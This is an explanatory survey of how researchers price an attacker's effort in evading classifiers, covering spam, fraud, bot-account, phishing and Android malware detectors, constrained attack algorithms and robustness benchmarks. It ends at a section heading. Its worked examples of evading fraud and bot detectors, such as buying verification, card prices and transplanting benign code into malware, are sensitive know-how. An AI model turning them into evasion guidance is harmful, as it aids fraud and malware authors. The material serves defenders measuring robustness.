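# Cost models of adversarial modifications beyond norm-bounded perturbations

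## Why distance alone does not measure an attacker's effort

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, a card payment as fraudulent or legitimate, or an account as a person's or a bot's. It learns from labelled examples how to weigh features, which are measurements such as the number of links in an email or the age of an account. In an evasion attack, someone takes an input that the trained classifier labels correctly and changes it until the classifier gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

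Every adversarial change requires the attacker to spend money or time, or to risk discovery. A cost model quantifies that burden. Defenders need the figure because they can rarely make evasion impossible, and often they only need to make it unprofitable. A fraud filter that costs $500 to fool, for example, protects a $200 payment well enough. Most robustness research has instead measured how far the changed input lies from the original, and has tried to build models that withstand every change within a fixed radius. This distance is a tolerable proxy for effort with photographs, but it can greatly overestimate or underestimate the effort of changing payments, accounts, programs and text.

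### A bot account with a price list

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) explains its method of measuring an attacker's effort with a toy Twitter-bot detector that has two features, an account's age and its number of replies. A slightly more detailed example shows more of the problems with measuring effort by distance alone.

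An account has r replies, b batches of likes and a verification flag v, which is 1 if the platform has verified the account and 0 if not. The detector computes r + b + 5v and flags the account as a bot when the total is under 8. The account starts at r = 1, b = 1, v = 0. Its total is 2, six points short. The attacker can only raise these values, one elementary change (an edit) at a time:

| Edit | Points gained | Price | Precondition |
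|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reply | 1 | $2 | none |
| Add a batch of likes | 1 | $3 | none |
| Get verified | 5 | $5 | r is at least 3 |

A precondition is something that must be true of the account before an edit is available. Six more replies would get the account past the detector for $12. Two replies followed by verification would do it for $9, ending at a total of 9. No cheaper option works, because without verification the attacker has to buy six points at $2 or more each, and verification requires paying for two replies first.

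### Two ways to pose the attack

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and x′ for the changed input. The cost function C(x, x′) gives the price of turning one into the other. The feasible set F(x) holds the inputs that can exist in the domain and that the attacker is able to produce from x. One standard problem asks for the cheapest input that evades:

minimise C(x, x′) over x′ in F(x), subject to f(x′) ≠ y

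Its answer is the minimal adversarial cost, $9 for the bot account. The other standard problem fixes a budget B, the most the attacker can spend, and asks for the worst input within it:

maximise loss(f(x′), y) over x′ in F(x), subject to C(x, x′) ≤ B

Here the loss is a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. Vorobeychik (2023) points out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that swapping the objective and the constraint turns either problem into the other. Both problems give the same answer about whether an attack exists, since a budget of B is enough exactly when the minimal adversarial cost is B or less. The owner of the bot account can't get it past the classifier with $8 but can with $9.

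The two problems can lead the attacker to choose different inputs. An attacker with $12 who solves the first problem still stops at $9 and a total of 9. One who solves the second buys another reply and ends at 10, further from the threshold. Biggio and Roli (2017), in their history of the field, *Wild Patterns*, consider the second attacker more realistic for judging security and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Some evidence supports their view. When Kulynych and colleagues attacked a real bot detector, a logistic regression, the lowest-cost successful attacks took 2.2 feature changes on average, but only 38% to 74% of them also fooled four other models trained on the same data. Attacks that pushed the detector to 75% confidence in the wrong answer took 3.9 changes on average, and 84% to 100% of them also fooled the other models. An attacker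 who isn't sure which model they face therefore has a reason to spend more than the minimum.

### From priced words to norm balls

Researchers modeled the attacker's costs before they measured attacks by distance. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the spammer Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and the cost of a whole rewrite is the sum over the changed features, which is called a modular cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost version of the message that the filter lets through, and sends it only if that cost is less than the value of a delivered spam.

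"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) tested three cost models for a spammer who gained 20 units from each delivered spam. The spammer could add words at 1 unit each, add words at 0.1 units per character, or only replace words with synonyms at 1 unit per replacement. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in the test corpus when they were unmodified. It missed all 481 when the spammer paid per added word, 477 when the spammer paid per added character, and 408 under synonym replacement. A filter that accounted for the spammer's best response reduced the misses under the per-word cost to 93. These spam filters are twenty years old and the absolute numbers matter little now, but the paper's cost model already allowed the cost of a change to depend on the feature and even on its value.

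A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, who gave minimal adversarial cost its name, used a simpler cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. In their example, removing the product's name from a sales pitch should cost more than removing most other words. They mainly studied an attacker who doesn't know the classifier and has to probe it with queries. For a linear classifier (one that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as the bot detector does) with continuous features, they showed that the best attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

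They also studied the special case in which every aᵢ is 1. They conceded that this is less expressive, but it makes some problems tractable. With yes-or-no features and equal weights, their attacker can find an evading message at no more than twice the minimal cost, using a manageable number of queries. Equal weights therefore entered the field partly because they made proofs easier. They also reduce the formula to a norm that no longer assigns different costs to different features.

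A norm measures the length of a vector, and the norm of the difference between two inputs is a distance between them. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The changes from the starting account to the account after the $9 attack are 2, 0 and 1, so the distance is 3 in L1, about 2.24 in L2 and 2 in L-infinity. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within some fixed distance of the original.

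Norms took over after a discovery about images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change δ to a picture that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) reported that every network it studied could be made to misclassify images by changes people could hardly see. Searching for the smallest such change is the same as searching for the lowest-cost evasion, except that it minimizes the length of the change instead of the attacker's cost. By Biggio and Roli's account, the purpose was to understand what networks learn, not to study attackers, and the smallest change is a natural choice for that purpose. Many readers thought the problem was peculiar to deep networks, but linear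 classifiers have it too, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted and people who worked on spam had known for ten years.

The budgeted problem got its now-standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They proposed to choose the model's parameters θ so as to

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

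where S is the set of changes open to the attacker. The quantity in brackets, averaged over the data, is the loss under attack: the model's loss when the attacker replaces every input with the worst one available. For S they took an L-infinity ball, because they wanted to capture which images look alike to a person, and they left richer notions of similarity to later research. Nothing in the formula requires a ball. S could just as well be every account that $9 can buy.

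In practice, researchers kept using norm balls. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty recent papers gave the attacker an input drawn from the data and allowed changes with a norm of at most ε. Security researchers adopted norms as well. Vorobeychik observes that they tended to use L1 or L2, while vision researchers used L2 or L-infinity, apparently out of habit rather than from an analysis of the threats. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write that explicit attacker costs had largely fallen out of use by then, and they set out to reintroduce them.

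### What a norm ball takes for granted

Anyone who uses an ordinary norm ball to describe an attacker's options assumes that every point in the ball is a real input, that a unit of change takes the same effort in every feature, that a change takes as much effort as its reversal, and that the order of changes doesn't matter. All four assumptions are roughly true for digital images. Any grid of pixel values is an image, every pixel is equally easy to alter, brightening a pixel is as easy as darkening it, and the pixels can be altered in any order. This may be why the assumptions got so little attention at first.

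Even with images, distance is a doubtful measure of effort. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. They also consider an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. Subtly altering the sign takes more effort than knocking it over, even though it is the smaller change, because it requires a lot of skill and may not work on the deployed system. Knocking the sign over always works and requires no skill or knowledge of machine learning. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling case.

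Outside images, each of these assumptions fails, including the assumption that every point in a norm ball is a possible input. Kireev and colleagues describe a fraud detector with two features, the transaction amount and the device that sent it, and a fraudster who starts with a $200 transaction from an Android phone. The device is usually represented by one-hot encoding, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the right category. A norm ball around that row is full of points such as 0.9 Android and 0.1 iPhone, which no phone can send.

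*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of excluding impossible inputs from an attack, using a large set of consumer loans. Running the usual attack and discarding the impossible results afterwards left 3.7 usable adversarial examples on average. Building the rules of the data into the attack, and barring it from fields the borrower can't change, produced 2,832.3 with the same budget. A defender who relied on the filter would have thought the model nearly unbreakable. Both attacks had a budget defined as an L-infinity radius of 0.1 on rescaled features, so this work corrects which inputs count as possible but still measures the attacker's effort by distance.

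The same $200 transaction shows that equal distances need not cost an attacker the same. Measured in dollars, raising the amount to $201 is a change of 1, and raising it to $2,000 is a change of 1,800. With one-hot encoding, switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is an L2 change of about 1.41, as is switching between any other two devices. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) identifies this large, fixed jump as a basic defect of L2 budgets on such data. A ball of radius 2 therefore includes the new phone and the extra dollar but excludes the $2,000 transaction. For the fraudster the ranking is probably the reverse, because another phone costs money, while typing a larger amount may cost nothing and brings in ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues ask whether a step to $201 is imperceptible and a step to $2,000 is not, and conclude that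 for such data the question has no clear meaning and may not matter anyway.

A defender can rescale the features until the distances look sensible, but the same researchers note that choosing the scale and the radius already requires knowledge of the domain. That choice is an implicit estimate of how much effort each change takes an attacker.

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) assigned a cost of 1 unit per step to changes an attacker can make within a day, such as editing the links on a page, and 4 units per step to changes that take weeks, such as ageing the domain. All four types of classifier they compared separated phishing from legitimate sites almost perfectly on ordinary test data (the weakest scored 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). For all four, the median minimum cost of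 evasion was 2 units. A count of changed features would have treated an edited link and an aged domain as the same amount of work, and would have hidden how much of each detector's strength depended on features that are quick to change.

The distance from x to x′ always equals the distance from x′ to x, but an attacker's effort differs between the two directions whenever an edit is easier to make than to undo. It takes malware authors almost no effort to add instructions that never run, whereas deleting instructions may stop the program from working. Biggio and Roli describe attacks on malware detectors in which the attacker may only increase instruction counts. Dalvi and colleagues allowed for this asymmetry in 2004. They required that no change have a negative cost and that a direct change from one value to another never cost more than going through a third, but they did not require a change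 and its reverse to cost the same.

A norm measures only the difference between the original input and the final one, so it does not capture the order of the edits. In the bot account example, two replies followed by verification is a valid attack. Verification followed by two replies involves the same three edits and the same $9 total, but the platform rejects the attacker at the first step.

### The bot account by distance and by price

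For a linear detector, one can calculate the distance to the decision boundary exactly. Kulynych and colleagues' formula divides the input's shortfall in points by the dual norm of the weights, which for L1 distance is the largest weight. The account is 6 points short and the weights are 1, 1 and 5, so the distance is 6/5 = 1.2. The nearest point on the boundary has r = 1, b = 1 and v = 1.2, which no real account can match because the platform can't verify an account 1.2 times.

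The other norms measure the attacker's effort no better. Under L2, the nearest boundary point has v at about 1.11 and includes fractions of a reply and of a batch of likes. Under L-infinity, reaching the nearest boundary point means raising all three features by 6/7.

Putting the real rules back one at a time shows what each of them is worth:

| Rules in force | Cheapest evasion | Effort |
|---|---|---|
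| Continuous values, equal prices | v = 1.2 | 1.2 units |
| Continuous values, real prices | v = 1.2 | $6 |
| Whole edits, real prices, no precondition | one reply and verification | $7 |
| Whole edits, real prices, precondition | two replies, then verification | $9 |

The second row illustrates Lowd and Meek's result. Verification yields one point per dollar, a reply half a point and a batch of likes a third, so the attacker spends all the money on verification. Prices alone therefore still lead to an impossible account. They do correct the ranking of inputs, which L1 distance gets wrong even among accounts that the attacker can produce. The account with four extra replies is at distance 4 and costs $8, while the one with two extra replies and verification is at distance 3 and costs $9.

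Such a gap can be far larger in real data. On the bot detector that Kulynych and colleagues attacked, the true minimal cost, measured in the same L1 units, was up to 26 times the continuous distance, and up to 486 times for attacks that had to reach 75% confidence. In those cases the distance made the detector look much weaker than it was. With the $2,000 transaction, the distance makes the model look stronger than it is, because the ball leaves out a cheap and profitable attack.

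The last $2 in the table pays for a second reply, which the attacker needs only to unlock verification. Its point is unnecessary because one reply and verification already add up to 8. Reweighting the features cannot account for this $2. With each feature priced correctly, an account with one reply and verification comes to $7, but no sequence of edits leads to that account.

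## Which inputs can exist and which edits are allowed

No platform can store the bot account with a verification value of 1.2. The account with one reply and verification could well exist, perhaps because the platform verified it before introducing the three-reply rule, but this attacker cannot produce it. The attacker can produce other accounts that evade the detector but no longer serve the bot's purpose. For example, if the bot exists to post links to a shop, its owner could get it past the detector by hiring someone to post about gardening instead, but the account would then sell nothing for the shop.

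A changed input raises three questions: whether it is valid, whether this particular attacker can produce it, and whether it still serves the attacker's purpose. Studies often combine these into a single test of realism, which can obscure which condition an input fails.

Zeng and colleagues separately varied validity (whether a record could exist) and capability (which fields the attacker can change). On a set of online card payments, an unconstrained attack lowered a neural network's score for ranking fraud above legitimate payments from 0.433 to 0.075, where 1 is perfect. None of the records that changed the model's prediction was valid. When the researchers repaired the category fields after every step, the same attack produced an average of 93.7 valid records that changed the prediction. When they also barred it from changing fields a fraudster can't reach, the average fell to 4.3.

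On their consumer loans, barring fields had the opposite effect. It raised the count of changed predictions with valid records from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though a ban only takes options away. The attack was already changing about 2,830 predictions before the ban, but only 73.2% of them came from valid records. The ban didn't reduce that total and apparently just stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair step didn't cover, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

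### Rules on a feature vector

The simplest rules limit one field to a range. For example, a payment must be more than zero, and a network packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes. Some fields are fixed, such as a credit bureau's records, which a borrower can't edit even though they can choose how much to ask for. Others can change in only one direction, like the age of an account. A category field must hold exactly one category. The most troublesome rules are formulas that link several fields. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists 94 range limits, 19 fixed fields and 10 linking formulas for a consumer loan dataset, and 360 formulas for a dataset of network traffic containing botnet connections.

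Suppose the bot platform also stores a total, t = r + b, the number of replies plus the number of batches of likes, which is 2 for the starting account. An attack that treats the fields of the feature vector as independent may raise t to 8 without changing r or b. Even the most basic consistency check will reject that record, because r + b is still 2. To raise that one number to 8 on the platform, the owner has to make six edits, each buying a reply or a batch of likes, for a total of at least $12.

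Loans have a less obvious version of this. The monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate i and the number of months n:

instalment = L · i(1 + i)ⁿ / ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1)

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months is $332.14. If an attacker changes only the instalment field to $300, the record describes a loan that no lender could have issued on those terms. A borrower who wants to pay $300 a month has to ask for about $9,032 instead. Changing the term won't produce a $300 instalment if the lender offers only 36 or 60 months, because the instalment over 60 months is $222.44.

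*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers enforce linking formulas less often than any other kind of rule, with 28 studies addressing them. In 14 studies, the researchers wrote the constraints by hand from domain knowledge. Leaving out a rule lets impossible records count as attacks and makes the model look weaker than it is, while including a false rule hides attacks that would work.

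### From real objects to features

A vector can satisfy every known rule and still correspond to no real object. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) addresses this difficulty by distinguishing the problem space, which contains the real objects (programs, documents, recordings), from the feature space, which contains the vectors that a classifier receives. A feature map φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z).

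Ideally, the attacker would work out which feature vector fools the classifier and then build an object that has it, but this is usually impossible. A malware detector, for example, may record only whether an app contains each of thousands of components, so many different apps share one vector and some vectors belong to no app. With images and audio, the attacker can at least follow gradients (the directions of change that raise the loss fastest) back through the feature map to the pixels or the sound. The feature map for software generally has no gradient, so the attacker has to change the program and see how the features change.

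An edit usually changes more than the attacker intended. To add a system call to an app, the attacker also needs valid parameters and the libraries the call depends on, and the detector may record those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker was aiming for the feature vector x + δ, the finished object has x + δ + η. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attack. The attacker often can't calculate them in advance, and the same inserted code can have different side effects in two different programs.

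Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four kinds of constraint:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics is what the object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so they define this by a set of automated tests that both versions must satisfy.
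- Plausibility is whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which often takes human judges to establish.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that routine cleaning leaves the object unchanged. If a tool that strips unused code also strips the attack, the attack fails before the classifier sees it.

Γ denotes all these constraints on real objects, and Ω denotes the constraints they imply on feature vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when an attack exists.

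The first gives a necessary condition: a real attack exists only if some change δ that Ω allows makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Any successful sequence of transformations changes the feature vector by some δ. Because the finished object obeys Γ, δ obeys Ω, so δ is already an attack in feature space. This argument assumes that Ω allows every change a real attack can produce. If a researcher adds a norm ball to Ω that doesn't constrain real attackers, the guarantee no longer holds, and finding no attack inside the ball doesn't rule out real attacks outside it.

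The second result gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that a feature-space attack exists and that for every change δ allowed by Ω, the attacker knows a valid sequence of transformations T that achieves it exactly:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ, with T(z) obeying Γ

Under this condition, a real attack exists, but the condition is much stronger than necessary because one achievable δ that fools the classifier would be enough. The proof also uses a stronger version, in which the attacker can change any single feature by any amount without affecting the others. The account with a stored total fails this version because no edit raises r without raising t. Image pixels nearly satisfy it, but software doesn't. However, a corollary covers attacks limited to the features the attacker can control exactly.

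They tested the approach on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The targets were DREBIN, a linear malware detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The attack only added code taken from benign apps. Depending on the detector and the margin of evasion, the code-transplanting tool processed 73.3% to 89.5% of the malicious apps without an error, and all of these evaded detection. The attack took less than 100 seconds for most apps. The hardened detector forced it to change more features, but each piece of transplanted code carries many features, so the hardening gave little protection, far less than the count of changed features suggested.

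### Keeping an attack within the rules

Most attacks on tabular data still work on feature vectors, so their designers have to keep the modified vectors valid. They usually start from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss, then moves the input back to the nearest point in the norm ball.

That last operation is called projection, and it extends easily to simple rules. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, attack images under a cap on each pixel's change, the valid range of pixel values and a shared L1 budget, and they enforce these three limits one after another after every step. For a category field, Zeng and colleagues set the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. For a loan, they replace the instalment with the value the formula gives. There is no equally simple method for hundreds of rules that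 share fields, because changing a field to satisfy one rule can break another.

Penalties are more general. Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language in which a user writes rules from feature values, original values, constants and ordinary arithmetic, joined by comparisons, "and" and "or". Including the original values makes it possible to write that a field is fixed or may only increase. Each rule then becomes a number that is zero when the record satisfies it:

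| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a ≤ b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | the sum of the two penalties |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

An account with a total of 8 and parts that add up to 2 gets a penalty of 6, the difference between the two. Under the rule "v = 0 or r ≥ 3", a verified account (v = 1) with one reply (r = 1) is 1 away from meeting the first condition and 2 away from meeting the second, so it gets the smaller value, 1, as its penalty. Like a norm, such a rule can't specify the order of the edits.

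Their gradient attack, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss it is trying to raise, and at each step it directly repairs the fields whose rules are unsuitable for gradients. They also built MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm. It starts from many copies of the original record, which is valid by definition, then mutates and recombines them, keeping the candidates that do best on fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. A further variant ran plain PGD and afterwards asked a mathematical solver for a valid record near the result. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack succeeded against the neural networks they trained:

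| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fools the model | Loans: both | Botnet traffic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 |

PGD's success rate against the botnet detector was 100% when the rules were not checked and 0% when they were enforced. MoEvA2 reached 100% under the same rules. Using a solver to repair records after the attack did not work because the solver, which does not use the classifier, either found no valid record nearby or found one that the model classified correctly. C-PGD failed on the botnet data because 360 penalties pulled its steps in conflicting directions.

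The constraints had therefore stopped particular algorithms without making the models harder to fool. The same caution applies to a defence that Simonetto and colleagues tried, which adds artificial features computed from pairs of real ones and requires the attacker to keep them consistent. On the loan network, it reduced C-PGD's success from 9.85% to 0, but MoEvA2's only from 97.48% to 80.43%. On the botnet network, MoEvA2's success fell from 100% to 0, though a better search might recover some of that.

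Later work has made gradient attacks more competitive. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) first runs an improved C-PGD, which handles the easy records quickly, and then uses the genetic search on the rest. This takes as little as a fifth of the computing time of the search alone. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which gives each rule its own weight and raises that weight for as long as the record breaks the rule. On the loan data, within an L2 radius of 0.4, this attack produced valid adversarial examples for 45.2% of records, against 19.4% for MoEvA2 and none for PGD. With a population ten times larger and about twice as many iterations, MoEvA2 reached 69.4%, against 56.6% for the new attack, but took six times the computing time per step. These success rates are only lower limits on what an attacker can do, and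 they can depend heavily on how long the search runs.

Nishad and colleagues also learn rules from data when nobody has written them down. They look for a weighted combination of features that stays close to zero in normal records and require the attack to keep it low. This was the only constraint they used for two sets of readings from water plants. A single upper limit excludes few impossible readings, so their 91.2% success on one of the plants is weaker evidence than the 45.2% on loans, where the rules come from how loans work. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that another attack, CaFA, learns which combinations of values don't occur together. CaFA still repairs records after changing them, using a solver that checks each record and, if necessary, alters some of the fields until it complies.

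Some methods reduce violations without eliminating them. The method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) fooled a model about as well as PGD while leaving roughly a tenth of the violation of the next-best attack. A smaller violation helps an attacker only if the check allows small errors. A lender's software that recalculates the instalment will reject a loan whether the stated instalment is off by $1 or $30.

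The remaining approach is to use only edits that can't produce an invalid input. The price list for the bot account does this, since it includes only things the platform lets an owner do. Adding working code to an app also fits this approach. FENCE, an attack from 2019, does something similar with feature vectors by picking the most influential field and updating every field that depends on it. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ranks it among the attacks that handle the widest range of constraints. However, somebody has to write the list of edits for each domain, and the search can't find an attack that needs an unlisted edit. This approach still has a clear advantage for a cost model, because an edit that somebody performs can have a price. Projections and solver corrections are calculations, and it isn't obvious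 what they would cost to carry out.

### What benchmarks count as a successful attack

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on loans, phishing, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. It counted an attack as failed if the adversarial example broke the rules for valid data. Models that did equally well on ordinary data differed widely in accuracy under attack. One loan model dropped from 69.5% accuracy to 7.9%, while the same architecture trained on adversarial examples dropped only from 73.9% to 70.3%. Among models with standard training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obeyed them, so the simpler attacks that ignore them can't be used even to rank models.

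The malware classifiers in *TabularBench* kept at least 92% accuracy under attack. This seems to contradict the Android experiment, but the two studies used different programs, models and limits on the attacker. *TabularBench* allowed changes up to an L2 distance of 0.5, while Pierazzi and colleagues set no distance limit. A model can withstand changes that small and still be defenceless against an attacker who inserts large pieces of ordinary code.

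Filtering out invalid records can also change which model appears most robust. When Zeng and colleagues attacked three types of model on the card payments without using gradients, a neural network was the most robust and a tree-based model the least. After filtering, the order reversed. Neither ranking measures how the models would perform against an attack that enforces the validity rules from the start, and they didn't run such an attack on the tree-based model.

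AURORA, a testing tool from November 2026, is less strict about invalid records. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, provide constrained versions of their attacks, which round whole-number fields and restore categories, and then weight the results by how far the altered records lie from the originals. Attacks within a threshold distance count in full. Beyond it, the weight keeps falling, reaching a tenth at twice the threshold but never zero. By their description, invalid categories add to the distance only once a record is past the threshold, so a nearby record with an impossible category can still count in full. Their definition of an invalid record also leaves out formulas between fields, so the loan with the $300 instalment would pass. A single score is convenient, but this one can count records that the system would reject,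 which pose no threat, and discount distant records that it would accept, which may pose a serious one.

### Whether the true label has to survive

Research on images normally requires an adversarial example to keep its true label. For example, a picture of a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon must still show a panda. One reason to keep the change small is to guarantee this. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement for tabular data and ask only that the changed input be feasible and within the attacker's budget. They argue that further requirements would be counterproductive, because an attacker who reaches their goal within budget is a threat whatever the input's true class.

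This makes sense where the label is a poor indicator of the harm. Suppose the owner of the bot account pays a person to write a third of its posts. It's debatable whether the account is still a bot, but the platform's problem is that the other two thirds of the posts are advertising spam. A test that excluded this case because the label is doubtful would miss a working attack.

Yet they count any change in the classifier's decision as success, even though the new decision is sometimes right. If an attacker deletes the malicious code from an app, a detector that then passes the app has made no mistake. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore require edits to preserve semantics, meaning the function the attacker cares about. This requirement is narrower than keeping the whole object similar, and it suits malware better than a norm ball or no requirement at all.

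Loans are harder to judge because a borrower who asks for $9,032 instead of $10,000 may really be more likely to repay, in which case the model's prediction should change. Some of the changed predictions that Zeng and colleagues counted in their loan data could be of this kind. The number can't be determined from the data, because nobody issued the altered loans and saw whether the borrowers repaid.

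The true label also matters when a defender trains on adversarial examples. The loss under attack uses the original label, so if an edit has made a risky loan safe, training on the edited example teaches the model to refuse a good borrower. A defender whose search for attacks allows edits that change the true label therefore has to recheck the labels before training on the results.

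## Putting a price on one edit

The bot account example gave the prices. For a real detector, the defender has to decide how many prices each feature needs and then find out what they are.

Lowd and Meek's weighted L1 cost, Σ aᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ|, needs the fewest parameters, one rate per feature. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) reports that all follow-up work on adversarial classification had used this formula or a variation of it. With rates of $2, $3 and $5, the formula gives the correct total for the $9 attack on the bot detector. It also gives $9 for the reverse of that attack, although this attacker cannot remove replies or give up verification.

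Separate rates for raising and lowering a feature solve that problem:

C(x, x′) = Σ ( uᵢ [xᵢ′ − xᵢ]⁺ + dᵢ [xᵢ − xᵢ′]⁺ )

Here [t]⁺ is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is the cost of raising feature i by one unit, and dᵢ is the cost of lowering it by one. For the bot account, every dᵢ is infinite, so the attacker cannot lower any feature. Kireev and colleagues also let uᵢ and dᵢ depend on the record the attacker starts from.

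Rates per unit make no sense for categories, and they fit badly when the tenth unit costs more than the first. The modular cost of Dalvi and colleagues drops them and allows any rule for each feature:

C(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

For a categorical feature, cᵢ can be a lookup table that lists a price for changing each value to any other, with a separate price for the reverse change. Kireev and colleagues used a simple version for card payments. They set the price of changing the device type at $0.10, because software can fake it, and the price of a new email domain at $0.20, because registering an address is harder to automate. Changing the type of payment card cost $20, roughly the price of another card on darknet markets.

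Their model of credit scores shows how a modular cost handles a price that rises along the scale. In "credit piggybacking", someone with a good rating agrees, for a fee, to share credit with someone whose rating is worse. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal closes half the gap between the buyer's score and the maximum of 1. If one deal costs K, raising a score from x to x′ costs

c(x, x′) = K · log₂( (1 − x) / (1 − x′) )

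Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Under a weighted L1 cost, the first change would cost five times as much as the second. The shape of this curve is more useful than its dollar values, because the $10,000 value for K is only an example and credit agencies don't publish how they compute scores.

### When one change alters the price of another

A modular cost adds up a separate price for each feature, so it is wrong whenever the price of changing one feature depends on another. One example is the average number of likes per tweet, a feature in the Twitter data that Kulynych and colleagues used. A like cost about $0.025 when they checked. Raising the average by one takes one like per tweet, or $10 for an account with 400 tweets. Kireev and colleagues' price table lists $0.025 for this feature, which is right only for an account with a single tweet. Buying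 tweets also lowers the average. If the 400 tweets average 2 likes each and the owner adds 100 tweets with no likes, the average falls to 1.6, and restoring it takes 200 likes, or $5.

Li and Vorobeychik studied a different interaction, in which one feature can stand in for another. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance". The author of a malicious script can copy a file with the Unix command cp or get the same result with cat. Under weighted L1, replacing a word means paying to delete one feature and again to add another, even though the message hardly changes. For yes-or-no features, they proposed

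C(x, x′) = Σᵢ min over changed j in Fᵢ of aᵢ |xⱼ′ − xᵢ|

where Fᵢ contains feature i and everything that can replace it, and the minimum covers only the members that the attacker has changed. A class in which the attacker has changed nothing adds nothing to the cost.

Suppose a message contains "money" but not "cash", and both words have a weight of 1. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the term for "money" compares its old value with the new value of "cash", which gives |1 − 1| = 0. The term for "cash" compares its old value with the new value of "money", which gives |0 − 0| = 0. The swap therefore costs 0, whereas it would cost 2 under weighted L1. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs 1.

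Swaps should probably not be free, since a misspelling puts some readers off, and Dalvi and colleagues had charged one unit per synonym ten years earlier. Adding a small fixed cost per swap would be easy. Still, the direction of the effect is clear. On emails from the energy company Enron, with an attacker who replaced letters, the substitution cost was well below the weighted L1 cost, and the difference grew with the number of permitted replacements. A defender who uses the weighted L1 cost would therefore wrongly rule out many attacks as too costly for the spammer.

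Designers of spam filters usually keep only the most telling words as features, so a spammer can replace them with substitutes the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on 5 to 1,000 words, and the number that worked best tended to be higher under attack than on unmodified mail.

Some purchases cover several changes at once. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. A cost function can include this as a fixed charge K, which the attacker pays once if they change anything in a group of features G:

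C(x, x′) = K · [1 if anything in G changes, otherwise 0] + Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

The first verification then carries the price of the card, and later ones are nearly free.

### Stretching the norm ball

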